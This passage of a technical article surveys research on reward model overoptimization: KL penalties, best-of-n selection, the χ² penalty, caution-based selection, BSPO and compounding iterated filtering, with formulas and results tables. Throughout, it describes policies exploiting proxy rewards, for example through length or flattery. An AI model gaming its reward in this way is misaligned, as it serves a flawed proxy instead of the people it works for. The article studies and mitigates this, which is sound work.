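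In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a heavier penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty can still help, since Ziegler and colleagues' model produced gibberish without one. But Gao and colleagues' result suggests that the benefit comes from stopping the policy at the right distance, which can't be determined from the proxy reward.

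Direct alignment algorithms have the same problem. They train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and their training objective includes the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, in place of a gold reward. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Policies with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight budget may favour exploits that need little change in behaviour.

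### How much optimisation the preference data can support

If the best distance depends on how good the reward model is, more preference data should allow a policy to move further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. In their simplified model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The designers have M comparisons, a share p of the possible answers suits any given prompt, and the policy may diverge from the reference by K nats. Its average gain over the reference is then at most

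$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K applies even with a perfect reward model. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they provide the policy with no information about any others. The expected best of m normal rewards grows only as the square root of log m.

A policy with a KL budget far above log(pM) therefore gains nothing from the excess and risks exploiting the proxy. Doubling the data adds only about 0.69 nats to the useful budget. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper bound on the gain by about 37%.

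Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n, and did the same for the exact KL-penalised optimum, which they approximated by exponentially reweighting the same answers.

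For both methods, the peak followed the square root of log M closely. With the smallest proxy, the fit explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for the reweighting. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well with that proxy, and slightly better when about a third of the labels were wrong, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined.

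The agreement between the methods suggests that the large difference in KL found by Gao and colleagues comes partly from how reinforcement learning reaches its solution, and not from the KL-penalised objective. However, the reweighted policy could choose only from 8,192 samples, so it could not make any answer more than 8,192 times as likely as in the pool. A trained policy network has no such cap, and this experiment trained only reward models.

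### Choosing n and softening the choice

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. This makes a peak easier to find than if the reward could rise and fall repeatedly. The turning point can also be a minimum, in which case increasing n first lowers the true reward and then raises it.

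The HedgeTune algorithm uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best value of n. The true scores might come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every request. Calibrating n is simple because one pool of answers is enough to estimate the result for every n, whereas each new penalty weight normally requires another training run.

Soft best-of-n offers finer control by drawing n answers and returning one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy reward. At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely to be returned, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. An answer still cannot become more than n times as likely as under the reference. The best λ is the one at which proxy and true reward are no longer correlated among the returned answers. Below that value, a higher proxy reward still tends to mean a better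 answer.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward for 95% of the answers and reversed the relationship in the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A small faulty region matters this much because best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, which falls in the top 5% about half the time when n = 14 and 92% of the time when n = 50.

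In a more realistic test, they trained very small proxies (44 million parameters) on labels from a gold model and made a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning n or λ recovered the peak true reward in cases where it rose and then fell. It was best not to select at all when the proxy was misleading from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets n for each request to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. At equal expected reward, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the KL-penalised optimum, which is the smallest possible. They first convert every proxy reward into its percentile rank, so the size of an exploit's reward doesn't matter. This differs from the earlier constructed case, where doubling an exploit's reward changed the KL-penalised policy but not best-of-n. KL-penalised training can therefore gain much of best-of-n's resistance to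 extreme rewards if designers use ranks instead of raw scores as the reward.

### Coverage and the χ² alternative

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, examined how good the result can be even with the best n. They compare best-of-n with a better target policy and measure two things. The reward error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference's own answers. The coverage coefficient C is the target policy's average density ratio to the reference, so a high C means that the reference rarely gives the answers the target favours. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

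$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term comes from the cap on the density ratio. No answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the average density ratio is at most n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average reward error on the chosen answers to √n times ε. The cap therefore limits exploitation, but this limit loosens as n grows.

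With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about n = 137, where each is about 0.12. The best possible method would fall short by about √C·ε, or 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of n closes this gap, because n has to be both large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid the proxy's worst errors.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one on the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised. The best policy under this penalty is

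$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where β is the penalty weight and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above λ instead of exponentially, and answers below λ are excluded. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 11 times likelier. Under a KL penalty with the same β, a rare answer could become about 22,000 times likelier. The algorithm samples from this policy by accepting or rejecting the reference's answers. Drawing more of them makes the approximation more accurate but does not increase the pressure on the proxy.

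The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, under each method, relative to its accuracy without selection. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. Both methods could draw up to 8,192 answers.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, χ² penalty | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
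| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

Best-of-n made answers worse than no selection only with the weakest reward model. With the Llama model, best-of-n and the χ² penalty were about equal even at this very large n. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, especially on MMLU. The comparison also favours the χ² penalty, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune n. They note that best-of-n should be close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as here, and expect a larger gap where quality comes in degrees.

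### Pessimistic selection

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that limiting the divergence is the wrong remedy. They say that best-of-n is already effectively KL-regularised unless n grows exponentially, which may explain why methods that add more KL regularisation improve on it so little. They consider the χ² penalty too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones.

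Their method, which they call caution, changes the reward instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the reference policy. It predicts badly for answers unlike those, and the size of its error becomes a penalty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y)=r(y)-\lambda\,\|\text{prediction}(y)-\text{representation}(y)\|^2$$

Best-of-n then uses the reduced reward. Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with the OASST reward model, training the small network only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 is harder than GSM8K, and BigBench-Hard has reasoning problems from other fields. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best n and at n = 512.

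| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

At n = 512, best-of-n has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 5.24 nats, and no answer is more than 512 times as likely as it is under the reference. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell by nine tenths from its peak. A method can therefore be strongly KL-regularised and still exploit a bad reward model almost completely.

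Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better on the two harder datasets, where the reward model was least useful. Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one published example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required format for the final number. Caution moved it down to 996th place. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. A test that separates format from correctness would be needed to measure how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

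### Staying where the reward model has data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, applied a similar idea during training and compared it with a KL penalty. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but the reward model may be unreliable in some places near that point and reliable in others far from it. They therefore keep the policy close to the data used to train the reward model.

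Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in that data. If this output gives a token zero probability, the token and any answer containing it are unsupported. In practice, the system has to treat very small probabilities as zero. During reinforcement learning, the method, BSPO, replaces the estimated value of every unsupported token with the lowest possible value and leaves supported tokens alone. A high score from the reward model can outweigh a KL penalty, but it cannot outweigh this replacement. The researchers prove that, with exact estimates, training ends with the best policy that uses only supported tokens, so in theory the method is a hard restriction on support.

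They compared answers that policies gave during training with the starting model's answers. The proxy agreed with a gold model on which was better 75.9% of the time when the policy's answer was supported and 58.1% when it was not. This is evidence that unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores. But unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so they tended to come from policies that had been under more pressure to exploit the proxy, which may explain some of the gap.

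In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an open language model, against proxy reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and scored the results with a gold model of 8 billion. They compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward and two methods that combine four reward models. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and its gold reward kept rising along with the proxy reward. With most of the alternatives, gold reward rose and then fell. When the researchers tried several KL penalty weights, the penalised policies began to lose gold reward at divergences from the starting point where BSPO was still improving.

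This is some of the best evidence that restricting support can beat a KL penalty, because both methods optimised the same proxies and the researchers varied the penalty. However, a gold model again judged the answers, and its scores are more consistent than people's preferences. The restriction also applies to one token at a time, so it allows unusual answers made of ordinary tokens. Flattery in familiar words would be fully supported, so BSPO would not prevent it if the reward model overrated flattery within its own data.

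### Filtering and retraining

Best-of-n has to generate and score n answers for every request. Developers can avoid this by training the policy to produce the answers best-of-n would select. *RAFT* (2023) repeatedly draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. It uses only the ranking of the answers, so the scale of the rewards matters little, as in ordinary best-of-n.

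*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReST as having two offline stages. The first adds the model's own samples to the original training data, and the second uses a learned reward to improve the policy on the enlarged dataset.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to match the distribution of best-of-n answers. Its loss combines the usual KL divergence with the same divergence in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning on selected answers, as in RAFT, uses only the opposite direction, which barely penalises unusual new outputs. With Gemma models, BOND outperformed other methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback on several benchmarks.

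All three methods need only one answer per request after training, but they lose best-of-n sampling's guarantee that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. A fine-tuned network only approximates the selected answers and may generalise from them in unexpected ways, so it can exceed this limit. Even if every round of training were exact, repeated rounds would raise the limit.

### The arithmetic of repeated filtering

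As before, F(y) is the chance that one answer from the reference scores no higher than y. For the best of n answers, the chance is F(y)ⁿ. If a model learns this distribution exactly and best-of-n is then applied to the new model with the same reward, the probability becomes

$$\big(F(y)^n\big)^n=F(y)^{n^2}$$

After k rounds the exponent is nᵏ, so k rounds of best-of-n are the same as one round of best-of-nᵏ. For example, five rounds of best-of-4 are the same as one round of best-of-1,024. Filtering compounds in the same way: keeping the top quarter of answers in each round leaves the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution after five rounds.

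The table applies this to the exploit from the earlier constructed case. The reference produces that exploit once in 10,000 answers, and the proxy ranks it above every other answer. The divergences come from the usual best-of-n formula, on the assumption that the ordinary answers are varied enough for it to hold.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL divergence from the original | Exploit's probability |
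|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.2 nats | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.9 nats | 0.10 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.3 nats | 0.34 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 8.7 nats | 0.81 |

Each round looks harmless because it moves the policy only 0.64 nats from the previous version, and five such steps add up to 3.2 nats. But the actual divergence from the original model after five rounds is nearly twice that, so developers need to measure divergence from the original rather than from the previous round. BOND's reference, or anchor, also moves during training, so divergence can compound in the same way.

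Because the rounds compound, retraining also requires much less sampling than best-of-1,024. Five exact rounds would need 20 samples per training prompt, and the resulting model would answer each request once, whereas best-of-1,024 would generate and score 1,024 answers every time. The retrained model would still produce the exploit as often as best-of-1,024 would.

Keeping some original data in every round slows the process but may not stop it. If half of each round's training data came from the original distribution and half from best-of-4, the cap on the exploit's density ratio after five rounds would be 47.5 instead of 1,024. But with enough rounds, the exploit's share of answers would still settle at about 46%.

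Training a new reward model in each round can reduce exploitation, because an exploit gains reward only in rounds whose reward model overrates it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning with fresh human feedback, assuming that the constants in their curve stay the same and that the distances from each round add up. Splitting a total distance d equally into k rounds then adds βd log k to the gold reward. The formula implies that the gold reward peaks k times as high, at k times the distance, but they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. The same benefit cannot be expected from an unchanged reward model, because its errors persist from round to round.
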